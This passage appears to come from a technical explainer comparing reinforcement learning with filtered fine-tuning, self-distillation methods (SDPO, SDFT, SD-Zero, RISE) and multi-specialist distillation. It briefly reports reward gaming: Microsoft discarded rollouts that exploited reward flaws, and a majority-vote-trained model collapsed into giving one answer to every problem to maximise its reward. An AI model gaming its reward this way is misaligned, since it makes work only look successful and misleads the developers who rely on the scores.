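Experiments can show how much these differences matter, and the results vary a good deal with the setup. Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO and GRPO using a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. They tuned every method and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

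| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ weights answers to correct for staleness and limits how much each update can change the model. With these changes, training only on successful answers came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it.

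Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. A model that writes nearly the same answer every time is unlikely to find a better one. GRPO kept more variety, apparently partly because it also trains on failures. When they changed RAFT++'s limits to preserve variety, it did better in the later stages.

They also looked for the source of GRPO's advantage over plain policy gradient. Dropping prompts on which every attempt had failed helped most. Their plain version gave each failure a reward of −1, so these prompts pushed the model away from everything it had written without giving it a better answer to learn from. Filtered SFT drops such prompts automatically because they leave no correct answers to train on.

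*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, under the usual way of modelling the problem, GRPO reduces to "filtered iterative SFT", and reports that the two perform comparably on school mathematics and number puzzles. But its version of SFT uses negative samples as well as positive ones, so it is closer to a simplified form of RL than to fine-tuning a model only on its own good answers.

Filtered SFT did much worse than GRPO in a test in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026). Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on only 100 problems, each of which required taking a range of integers, applying a series of filters and transformations, and reporting a single number. GRPO training used 19,200 attempts over 300 steps, each sampled from the current model. For filtered SFT, Chaudhry sampled the same number of attempts from the starting model all at once, 192 per problem, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. Chaudhry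 used 27 runs to search for good SFT settings, but a single existing recipe for GRPO.

On a mix of easy, medium and hard problems, GRPO reached 78.8% on held-out problems. Filtered SFT reached 69.6%, barely above the starting model's 67.3%.

GRPO might benefit from ignoring problems that the model always or never solves. Chaudhry tested this by restricting training to the 73 problems that the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Filtered SFT got 66.9% and GRPO 77.8%, so restricting the problems didn't close the gap.

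Repeating the loop helped somewhat. Three rounds of training on the 73 problems, each using answers from the latest model, brought filtered SFT to 70.1%. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The gain is uncertain because evaluating the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

The missing gain was mostly on hard problems. GRPO scored 58.0% on these after training on the mixed set, compared with 29.0% for the starting model and at most 29.7% for any single-round SFT version. This is consistent with the makeup of the SFT data, where only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard problems, even though these were about a third of the problems in the mixed set. Chaudhry didn't limit the number of answers per problem, and acknowledges that doing so might narrow the gap.

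Differences in setup could explain why the two experiments had different results. Xiong and colleagues had an enormous supply of problems and sampled from the current model in every iteration. Chaudhry had at most 100 problems and sampled once, or three times in the repeated version. Many firms have a limited set of cases with known answers, so Chaudhry's setup is relevant to them, although it covers only one synthetic task and one model. A firm could copy Xiong's setup, which worked better, but it would then have to alternate between generating answers and updating weights throughout training, as it would for RL. It would avoid having to learn from failures, but that isn't what makes RL expensive.

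RL's advantage in Chaudhry's test was reliability. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model already solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. So GRPO mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. That would still help the support firm, which sends each customer one reply.

Chaudhry also describes work by Zhu and colleagues that tests the two parts of the RL signal separately. Reinforcing correct answers alone improved accuracy on a single attempt but made success less likely over many attempts. Penalizing wrong answers alone often matched GRPO. If that holds more widely, the penalty for wrong answers, which filtered SFT discards, may be more useful than the reinforcement of correct ones.

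### Repetition without a check

Suppose the firm dispenses with the verifier and trains the model on everything it writes. The average update is then

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the model has nothing to learn from its own unfiltered answers. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the same point in terms of information: sampling from a model can't create any. They find the most support for the idea that RL helps because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A fairly simple verifier then narrows down the behaviours that training has to consider.

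A real round uses a finite sample, so the update isn't exactly zero, and sampling errors tend to reduce variety. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that fits those samples exactly will never write it again. If every round fits n samples exactly, the chance that two of the model's answers differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. With 100 samples per round, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. Real models don't fit their samples this closely, so they would usually lose variety more slowly.

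Favouring likely answers narrows the distribution much faster. In the example with three replies, a sampling temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before normalising. This raises the probability of the wrong decision from 0.90 to 0.99 in one round, even though that reply is the worst of the three.

Random selection doesn't help either. Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward decided by a coin flip, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. With a reward for giving an explicit final answer, right or wrong, it fell to 63.7%. Each reward was tested in a single run. Methods such as SDPO, SDFT and SD-Zero bring in information another way, usually through the prompt given to the copy of the model that acts as teacher.

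### Majority answers as a substitute for labels

A firm without known answers to check against might have the model answer each question many times and count the most common answer as correct. This works when the model's mistakes are scattered. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the correct answer is easily the most common.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) built an RL method on this idea. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the method gave a reward of 1 to every answer that agreed with the majority. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it about matched the best results of RL with the true answers.

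On the third and most difficult set, of about 17,000 problems, the method improved for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its best score was about 75% of the final score of RL with true answers. After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Its reward had jumped, because the training rewarded the model for giving matching answers, and giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward.

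The model was trained with RL rather than SFT, but the selection rule caused the problem, and fine-tuning on majority answers has the same problem. It could be worse for refunds, where only two decisions are possible. If a model wrongly approves a certain kind of refund 60% of the time, a vote over many answers will usually label approval as correct, and training will make the mistake more common.

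Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- They could stop at the right moment by checking accuracy on a small labelled set, amounting to 1% of the training data.
- Taking the majority answers once, from the starting model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The model could no longer change the labels by changing its own answers.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems worked for three full passes through the data, with results comparable to RL on the whole set with true answers. Selecting the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself didn't require any labels.

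*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same pattern of early success and later collapse for other rewards derived from the model itself. It says these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, and it also finds that small datasets prevent collapse. Training on agreement can therefore improve a model on questions it already sometimes answers correctly, but a firm needs at least some known correct answers to tell when to stop training.

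### Microsoft's restarts

Microsoft AI repeatedly used self-distillation alongside RL in training MAI-Thinking-1. During an RL run, the company saved the model's rollouts. It then fine-tuned a checkpoint from before RL on those rollouts and resumed RL from the fine-tuned model.

Microsoft's early RL runs sometimes collapsed because of small numerical differences between the software that generated text and the software that trained the model. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before anyone could see it. Fine-tuning a clean model on the saved rollouts preserved the progress without the damage. It also let Microsoft transfer that progress to newer base models, switch to its normal chat format, and filter out rollouts that had exploited flaws in the reward.

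Fine-tuning on about a million rollouts was enough to match the model that RL had produced, so SFT could reproduce the gains of a long RL run once RL had made them. Microsoft found that many more rollouts brought little benefit and risked narrowing the model's outputs, which would leave RL with less to explore.

Including rollouts that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as using only successful ones. Filtering made little difference here because the teacher and student were different models. The RL-trained teacher was already much better than the student, and even its failed rollouts showed how it reasoned. When a model trains on its own current answers, there is no such difference, so all of the information has to come from the filter. Microsoft eventually used only successful rollouts because it had more than enough of them.

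Microsoft's other choices were also meant to prepare the model for more RL. After RL resumed, results were better if the fine-tuning rollouts had come from a range of strong checkpoints rather than the last one alone, possibly because those rollouts were more varied. Adding more prompts worked better than adding more answers per prompt, and choosing rollouts at random worked better than choosing the shortest. Microsoft also used dropout during fine-tuning, randomly disabling 15% of certain connections to raise entropy and help prevent collapse.

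Self-distillation thus saved Microsoft from repeating RL it had already done. It prolonged the RL runs but did not replace them, since the company returned to RL for further gains after each restart. Restarts after collapses became rarer as the software improved.

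## Models that act as their own teacher

A firm often has more information than a pass-or-fail check provides. The support firm might have a good reply from an employee, the correct decision on a refund, or an error message from the order database. On-policy self-distillation gives this privileged information to one copy of the model, the teacher, which grades answers that another copy, the student, wrote without it.

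The method relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to do a task better after reading an example or a correction in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Training tries to make that improvement permanent. If x is the original prompt, c the privileged information and y the student's answer, the loss is

Σₜ KL( π(·|x, y<ₜ) ‖ π(·|x, c, y<ₜ) )

where y<ₜ is the part of the answer before token t. The two distributions differ only in c, so this is OPD with the model's own better-informed probabilities as the grades. The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as constants in each update. Otherwise the loss could fall simply because the teacher learned to ignore c.

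### From an error message to a loss

Suppose the support firm's model also writes small programs and is prompted to write a function that returns a customer's average refund. The model's function is one line, `return sum(refunds) / len(refunds)`. A test runs it for a customer with no refunds, and Python stops with `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, now builds a second prompt containing the original question, the error message and an instruction to solve the question correctly. It places the failed program after this prompt, as if the model had written it in reply. The model, acting as the teacher, then computes probabilities at every position in the program without generating any new text.

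Say that at the start of the function's body the student gave "return" a probability of 0.9 and "if" a probability of 0.1. With the error message in the prompt, the same model gives "return" 0.3 and "if" 0.7, because an "if" could deal with the empty list. The grades are log(0.3/0.9) ≈ −1.1 for "return" and log(0.7/0.1) ≈ +1.9 for "if". The loss at this position is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

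and reducing it moves probability from "return" to "if". At the next token, "sum", the error message may make hardly any difference, and then the loss is close to zero. GRPO would have penalized every token of the program equally.

The actual method compares probabilities for the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and treats all other tokens as one group. It also replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related but symmetric measure, which makes training more stable.

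### SDPO: learning from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* tested SDPO on 131 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final accuracy. Training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, although training used only half of each problem's tests. The result therefore measures how well a model learns a fixed set of problems, not how well it handles new ones.

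On held-out questions in science and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better in biology. These tasks gave no error messages. When one attempt at a question succeeded, SDPO added it to the prompt the teacher used to grade the failed attempts.

SDPO has two possible advantages over GRPO, a more informative signal and a separate grade for each token. Both seem to matter, because when the researchers averaged each attempt's grades into a single number, SDPO lost some accuracy but still beat GRPO.

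Error messages can also help when every attempt fails, which is when GRPO learns nothing. The researchers picked nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the original model. The initial teacher could solve hardly any of these problems even with the feedback in its prompt, but it only had to recognise that something in an attempt was wrong.

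SDPO is RL, as the paper's title indicates. The model makes attempts, an environment responds, and the update is a policy gradient with the teacher's grades in place of the usual advantage. Only the environment is external to the model. SDPO isn't SFT, because the student never trains on a supplied answer.

The researchers tried an SFT version, in which the teacher wrote new programs with the feedback in its prompt and the student trained on those that passed. This reached 42.7%, slightly more than GRPO but well below SDPO. The result is encouraging for a firm that can run tests and wants to avoid RL, though it comes from a single benchmark.

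### SDFT: learning from demonstrations

Many firms have no environment that returns useful errors but do have examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) for this case. The algorithm is short:

1. Take a prompt and an expert's answer to it.
2. Have the student answer the prompt without the expert's answer.
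3. Show the teacher the prompt and the expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way, and compute its probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
4. Move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked better in practice.

On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time as the teacher, with the expert's answer in its prompt. To check whether the teacher was only copying the answer, Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher was also closer to the original model than an SFT-trained model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

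SDFT beat SFT in most experiments. In one, a model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. On questions that relied on the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

The result on medical questions may be the most relevant to a support firm, because the training data contained answers but no reasoning. An employee's old replies likewise record what the employee wrote to the customer but not how the employee reached the decision. SFT on the medical answers lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%.

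*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives some reason to be cautious about SDFT's advantage in learning new tasks. Its theoretical analysis finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT when a model learns a single task. SDFT also took about four times as long to run as SFT.

SDFT uses demonstrations from an outside source, which needn't be people, so a firm could use text from several teacher models. The student trains on its own text, and the expert's answer appears only in the teacher's prompt, so the method is not ordinary SFT despite its name. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the update is equivalent to RL with an implied reward, which is how much more likely the student's answer becomes when the demonstration is in the prompt. But no verifier checks that answer, and a bad demonstration produces a bad reward. Shenfeld and colleagues describe SDFT as a complement to RL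 and suggest using it before RL.

### SD-Zero: learning from a verdict

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes SD-Zero, a method whose only external inputs are a set of questions and a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong. It requires no demonstrations or error messages.

In the first phase, the model answers 10,000 questions, about half of them correctly, and then revises each answer three times. For each revision, it receives a correct answer with the phrase "Let me rephrase the above solution", or a wrong answer with a phrase telling it to start over. About 6,000 revisions that end in a correct answer go into an SFT dataset. The model trains on this dataset both to write the revision when given the first attempt and the verdict on it, and to write the whole sequence of attempt, phrase and revision when given only the question.

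The second phase is on-policy self-distillation. The student answers 9,000 more questions once each, and the verifier marks the answers. A frozen copy of the phase-one model then receives the student's attempt and the verdict in its prompt and grades every token of the attempt.

Average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | What comes from outside | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
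|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| SFT | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| SDFT | Worked solutions | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| GRPO | Verdicts | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Rejection sampling, then SFT | Verdicts | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| SD-Zero, first phase only | Verdicts | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| SD-Zero, both phases | Verdicts | 60.3% | 51.5% |

All the methods that generate their own text had a budget of about 220 million tokens. For GRPO, this meant a short run of one pass through the questions, with four attempts at each. According to the paper, GRPO might benefit from more training, so the table compares the methods only at small budgets and doesn't show which would do best with longer training.

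Most of SD-Zero's gain came from its first phase, SFT on the model's own filtered text, which contributed 7.8 of 10.5 points for Qwen and 9.2 of 10.4 for Olmo. This phase differs from ordinary rejection sampling mainly in keeping the failed attempt in the training example, so that the model learns how to get from a mistake to a correct answer. This result supports replacing RL with SFT more strongly than anything in the second phase does, though a firm would still need a verifier.

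The second phase is a form of OPD in which the reward enters through the teacher's prompt. It has the same components as RL, but the reward doesn't multiply the update directly. This phase roughly halved the length of the answers, which had grown because the model had learned to write out its mistakes before correcting them. Used alone, it barely helped, because the original Qwen model's revisions gave the student little to learn from. Revising its answers to competition problems gained that model only 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 after the first phase. Replacing the frozen teacher with the improved student and continuing training added at least three more points on one mathematics dataset.

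### When the teacher has too much information

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" and then reconsider. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model with the solution in its prompt mostly stops doing this. They took 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could solve only some of the time, and varied what its prompt contained:

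| Added to the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of uncertainty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written without seeing the solution, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in the prompt, the score fell to 20.2%. Filtering for correctness couldn't have prevented this, since every answer in both sets was correct. The model had learned to write with a confidence that only made sense if it already had the solution. Putting the correct answer into the prompt, as STaR does, could carry a similar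 risk.

Training on the student's own text didn't solve the problem. SDPO with full solutions cut the model's AIME score by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test whether the loss of uncertainty was a cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Accuracy also fell, but by less.

SDPO had done well on chemistry and programming, and Kim and colleagues think the difference lies in how varied the tasks were. The chemistry questions came in only six types. In their own experiments, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. Training on a small set also hurt performance on unfamiliar problems more. A support firm whose refund cases are mostly alike might therefore see good results on its usual tests but handle unusual cases worse, so it should test those separately.

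*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports another explanation, which is that the student learns an average of its teachers. For example, two refund requests may look identical until someone checks the order and finds that only one is valid. Each request's teacher has the decision in its prompt, so one goes straight to "approved" and the other to "denied". The student can't tell the requests apart, so it minimizes forward KL by giving each word a probability of one half. It should look up the order, but it doesn't learn this from the teachers because neither needed to do it.

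The gains may not even come from the content of the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* also describes an experiment where the teacher received a solution to a different problem, and the gains were about as large. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that the extra information works as a "thinking switch". According to *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), one study found that much of the teacher's signal falls on punctuation and common words, and that the loss looks the same for right and wrong answers. If so, grading every token is less useful than it seems.

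The harm depends on what goes into the prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, treats information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution. Worked solutions are therefore risky, while an error message reveals much less.

### Leaks, collapse and weak models

Along with the teacher's knowledge, the student sometimes learns phrases that only make sense given the teacher's prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found students beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when their prompts included no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this, though the researchers call it a heuristic fix.

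*What are the problems with self-distillation?* (2026), an online essay, attributes some failures to the teacher having to continue the student's text. If the right answer is 7 and the student has written that it might be 3, the teacher has the answer but must continue text that contradicts it, so its probabilities from then on may be a poor guide to what the student should write next. The essay mentions a run in which the student ended normal-looking answers with "This was a demonstration of an example answer" shortly before its output degenerated.

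Self-distillation can collapse quickly on tasks with many steps. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the entropy of the model's output rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 training steps, and the reward later fell to zero. Adding GRPO to self-distillation didn't prevent the collapse, while training with GRPO alone remained stable. The paper's explanation is that the student spreads its probability over many tokens when it can't match the teacher's targets without the information the teacher has.

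Developers also have to decide how fast the teacher should change. In the SDPO experiments, a teacher that always had the student's latest weights reached 36.1% on the programming problems before training diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and teachers that changed slowly did slightly better. But on mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that even a slowly changing teacher did worse than a frozen one. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

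All these methods need a model that can make good use of its prompt. On science questions, SDFT beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion-parameter one, but did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter one. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Firms that want a small, cheap model are the most likely to run into this limit. Larger models can have other problems. SDFT made a 4-billion-parameter model worse at competition mathematics when He and colleagues trained it with its long reasoning switched on.

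### Choosing a teacher for each token

Several later methods give the teacher less information or limit its influence. *MASS* (2026) masks parts of the solution, and *iSDFT* (2026) no longer trains the student to match the teacher's distribution completely.

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, use seven teachers, all copies of the same model. One is given the full solution, and the others are given the final answer and different parts of the solution. For each token of the student's text, the teachers vote on whether the token should become more or less likely. The method then picks the teacher on the winning side whose distribution is furthest from the student's. The vote is meant to settle the direction of the correction, and choosing by distance favours a teacher that adds new information.

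On three sets of competition problems, this method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 51.1% to 57.0%, compared with 54.0% for a single teacher with the full solution. It raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 76.4% to 79.2%, compared with 77.6% for the single teacher. With SDPO, all three model sizes in the study ended up with lower scores than they started with. The reported scores are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues checked every method on the test problems during training and reported its best result. They didn't compare the method with GRPO.

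A simpler change, giving one teacher only the first three quarters of the solution, accounts for most of the improvement and got Qwen3-1.7B to 56.2%. Adding more teachers helped only when the method selected well among them. Averaging the losses from all seven gave 53.7%, less than using the full-solution teacher alone.

### Extrapolating a teacher from an RL run

RISE, a method from Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, uses no privileged information at all. Each round starts with an ordinary GRPO update. RISE then compares the updated model with an earlier checkpoint and creates a teacher by going further in the same direction:

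log q = log π_old + β (log π_new − log π_old) + constant

Here β starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 during training. If there are two possible tokens and GRPO has raised the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.60, the teacher gives it about 0.62. The student then trains towards the teacher's probabilities on the attempts it has already written. Another version extrapolates the weights themselves.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.0% with GRPO and 62.7% with the better version of RISE. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the scores were 47.6% and 56.4%. Adding SDPO to GRPO lowered the Qwen model's score to 55.9%. In programming, RISE learned faster than GRPO but reached about the same final accuracy.

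RISE takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as GRPO and still depends on it. When Li and colleagues removed GRPO and extrapolated from self-distillation alone, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell to 2.4% within 60 steps, and the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit. Extrapolation amplifies the latest change to the model, so the reward is needed to ensure that the change is an improvement.

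## How several specialists are combined into one model

SDPO and RISE improve one model on one set of tasks. Most developers want a single model that is good at many things, and RL on one of them can make the model worse at another. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. Many developers now deal with it in four steps:

1. Make several copies of a base model, usually after some general SFT.
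2. Train each copy with RL in one domain, which turns it into a specialist.
3. Collect the specialists' written answers, or have the specialists grade a student's answers.
4. Train one student on the result.

The developer runs RL at the second step, so distillation at the fourth can't save that compute. In the main experiment by Ma and colleagues, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the specialists in mathematics and instruction following each trained on about 175,000 attempts, and the one in software engineering on about 150,000. A single RL run on all three domains used a similar number per domain. Distilling the specialists took additional attempts, although the student needed only 25,000 to 30,000 to approach their level in instruction following and software engineering.

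The main benefit to the developer is easier organisation. Each specialist can have its own rewards and settings, and a failed run sets back only one domain.

### Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers

The simplest way to combine specialists is to collect each one's answers to prompts from its own domain, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. Microsoft AI did this for MAI-Thinking-1 with three specialists, one for STEM subjects and competitive programming, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

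As in its restarts, Microsoft took rollouts for the first two domains from several checkpoints of each RL run, favouring later ones. It kept several correct rollouts per prompt and removed only those with degenerate reasoning. A correct answer can still be rude or badly organised, so for helpfulness and safety Microsoft also used AI judges and simple rules to score style, structure and known defects. The final mixture was:

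| Domain | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The two columns differ so much because the average STEM example was roughly 25 times as long as the average helpfulness example. Microsoft found it important to balance the mixture by number of examples, and reports that helpfulness and safety weren't harmed by their tiny share of tokens.

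After four passes through this data, Microsoft gave the model a light RL stage to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals. The see-saw effect returned, with reasoning slowly deteriorating unless Microsoft kept some STEM and coding problems in the mix and allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Since this stage targeted helpfulness and safety, it may have repaired any weakness the SFT mixture left in those areas.

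*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer StepFun. The specialists covered seven areas, including mathematics, tool use, long documents and human preferences. They answered prompts drawn from the same distribution as the model's original SFT data, and StepFun used rejection sampling to discard answers with faults such as mixed languages and overthinking. The student started from a checkpoint that had not undergone SFT or RL, so it had to learn all the specialists' skills from their answers.

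StepFun considers merging through SFT more stable and efficient than combining the domains directly through RL, but it still ran a large RL stage afterward. The reported gains from that stage were 3.2% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 10.6% on the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test. Both companies therefore used RL before and after merging, and SFT replaced it only for the merging step.

### Grading the student's own answers

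MOPD changes the third and fourth steps. In Xiaomi's version, the student starts from the same general SFT checkpoint as the specialists, whose weights no longer change. Each update then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from all the domains.
2. Have the student write one answer to each prompt.
3. Send each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain.
4. Have the specialist compute its probabilities at every position of the answer, without writing anything itself.
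5. Move the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence between the student π and q_d, the specialist for the prompt's domain d, averaged over the answer's positions. It differs from the loss in OPD with a single teacher only in the choice of q_d.

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of computing the update. One uses only the grade for the token the student wrote, limited to between −5 and 5. The other uses the specialist's 64 most likely tokens at each position, with a correction to the KL sum. Without the correction, the student could lower its loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list. For a token to which the specialist gives a probability of 0.8, the loss would be lowest when the student gives it 0.8/e, or about 0.29. The correction adds the specialist's probability minus the student's (q_d − π) for each listed token, which moves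 the minimum back to 0.8.

Xiaomi's 94% recovery came from the single-token version, which recovered between 91% and 95% in each of the three domains. The 64-token version recovered 91% overall. Xiaomi also used MOPD on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. That student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks by at most 1.8 points and trailed on the other two by at most 2.2 points.

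The process can be repeated. Starting from the merged student, Ma and colleagues used RL to train new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled them into a new student. With the first specialists' performance set at 100%, the new specialists averaged 103% and the new student 98.6%. The second round of distillation could improve the student only because more RL had improved the specialists.

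### Which models developers use as teachers

A teacher in MOPD doesn't have to be a specialist trained for the purpose. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained in several successive RL stages, where later stages eroded earlier skills. Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the model, used the final checkpoints from the earlier SFT and RL stages as teachers. The student answered prompts from those stages' training sets. The distillation stage doesn't need the large group of answers to each prompt that GRPO does, because the teacher's probabilities provide the comparison.

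DeepSeek uses many more teachers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained each specialist with SFT and then RL, and distilled more than ten of them into one model. The distillation loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL to each specialist, with weights that usually reflect the specialist's importance. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it finds that grading only the sampled token gives noisy gradients and often destabilizes training. Ma and colleagues saw no such problem, which they think is because their students and teachers started from the same checkpoint and remained similar.

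Storing a probability for each of more than 100,000 tokens at every position would take too much memory. DeepSeek instead stores the vector from which the teacher's last layer computes those probabilities, and recomputes the probabilities during training. By *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the number of teachers had grown to over 40, and they could come from different stages of development and even have different architectures.

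Other developers' recipes differ mainly in how they divide the work. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had nine teachers, separated by domain and level of reasoning effort. It also reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 used strong intermediate checkpoints to recover abilities lost during successive RL stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model, with KL divergence as the only objective. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Xiaomi's recipe can add an ordinary reward to the teachers' grades.

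*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a semiconductor engineering model whose four teachers, for technical questions, coding, images and agentic tasks, were trained with SFT instead of the usual RL. MOPD can therefore run without specialist RL. Teachers trained with SFT still depend on their training text for new skills, so anyone using this method needs a good source of that text.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) points out that most of these systems choose the teacher from a label on the prompt. This could be awkward for the support firm when a customer asks where an order is and also wants a refund, because the firm has to send the whole answer to one specialist, although half of it is outside that specialist's domain.

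### Why some domains learn less than others

Combining specialists doesn't always work as evenly as it did in Xiaomi's experiment. Gao and colleagues trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from a 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 model. When they distilled each specialist into its own student, the three students together recovered 88% of the specialists' gain. A single student taught all three domains with plain MOPD recovered only 35.6%, and instruction following suffered most.

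The three teachers rarely disagreed by much, so conflict between them is unlikely to explain this. The highest of their three probabilities was more than about 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of tokens. Training without the tokens they disagreed on most made the student slightly worse.

The main problem was the length of the answers. When a loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, a domain with n_d prompts and an average answer length of L_d receives the share

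n_d L_d / Σⱼ n_j L_j

of the total weight. Answers in mathematics and coding averaged about 10,500 tokens, and those in instruction following 409. Instruction following therefore made up 20.3% of the prompts but 0.99% of the tokens. To give it a third of the tokens by adding prompts, Gao and colleagues would have needed over 33 times as many. They made three changes instead:

- **Equal weight for each domain.** They divided a target share of one third by each domain's actual share of tokens. Each instruction-following token then counted 32.7 times, and tokens in the other two domains about 0.7 times. This added 1.17 points to the average score, nearly all of it from instruction following.
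- **More weight for domains that are further behind.** The average size of a teacher's grades shrinks as the student approaches that teacher, so Gao and colleagues gave more weight to domains where the grades were still large. This added 0.72 points. A rule that favoured small grades kept increasing the weight on instruction following, which had already converged, and training collapsed at step 74.
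- **Up-to-date grades.** To save computation, a trainer may make several updates from one batch of answers. The student's probabilities change after each update, but its grades usually still use the old ones. Recomputing the student's part added 0.81 points, with no measurable increase in training time.

With all three changes, recovery rose to 83.4%. Part of that increase came from using batches of answers four times as large and making four updates from each batch. Plain MOPD with these settings already recovered about 54%, going by the reported scores.

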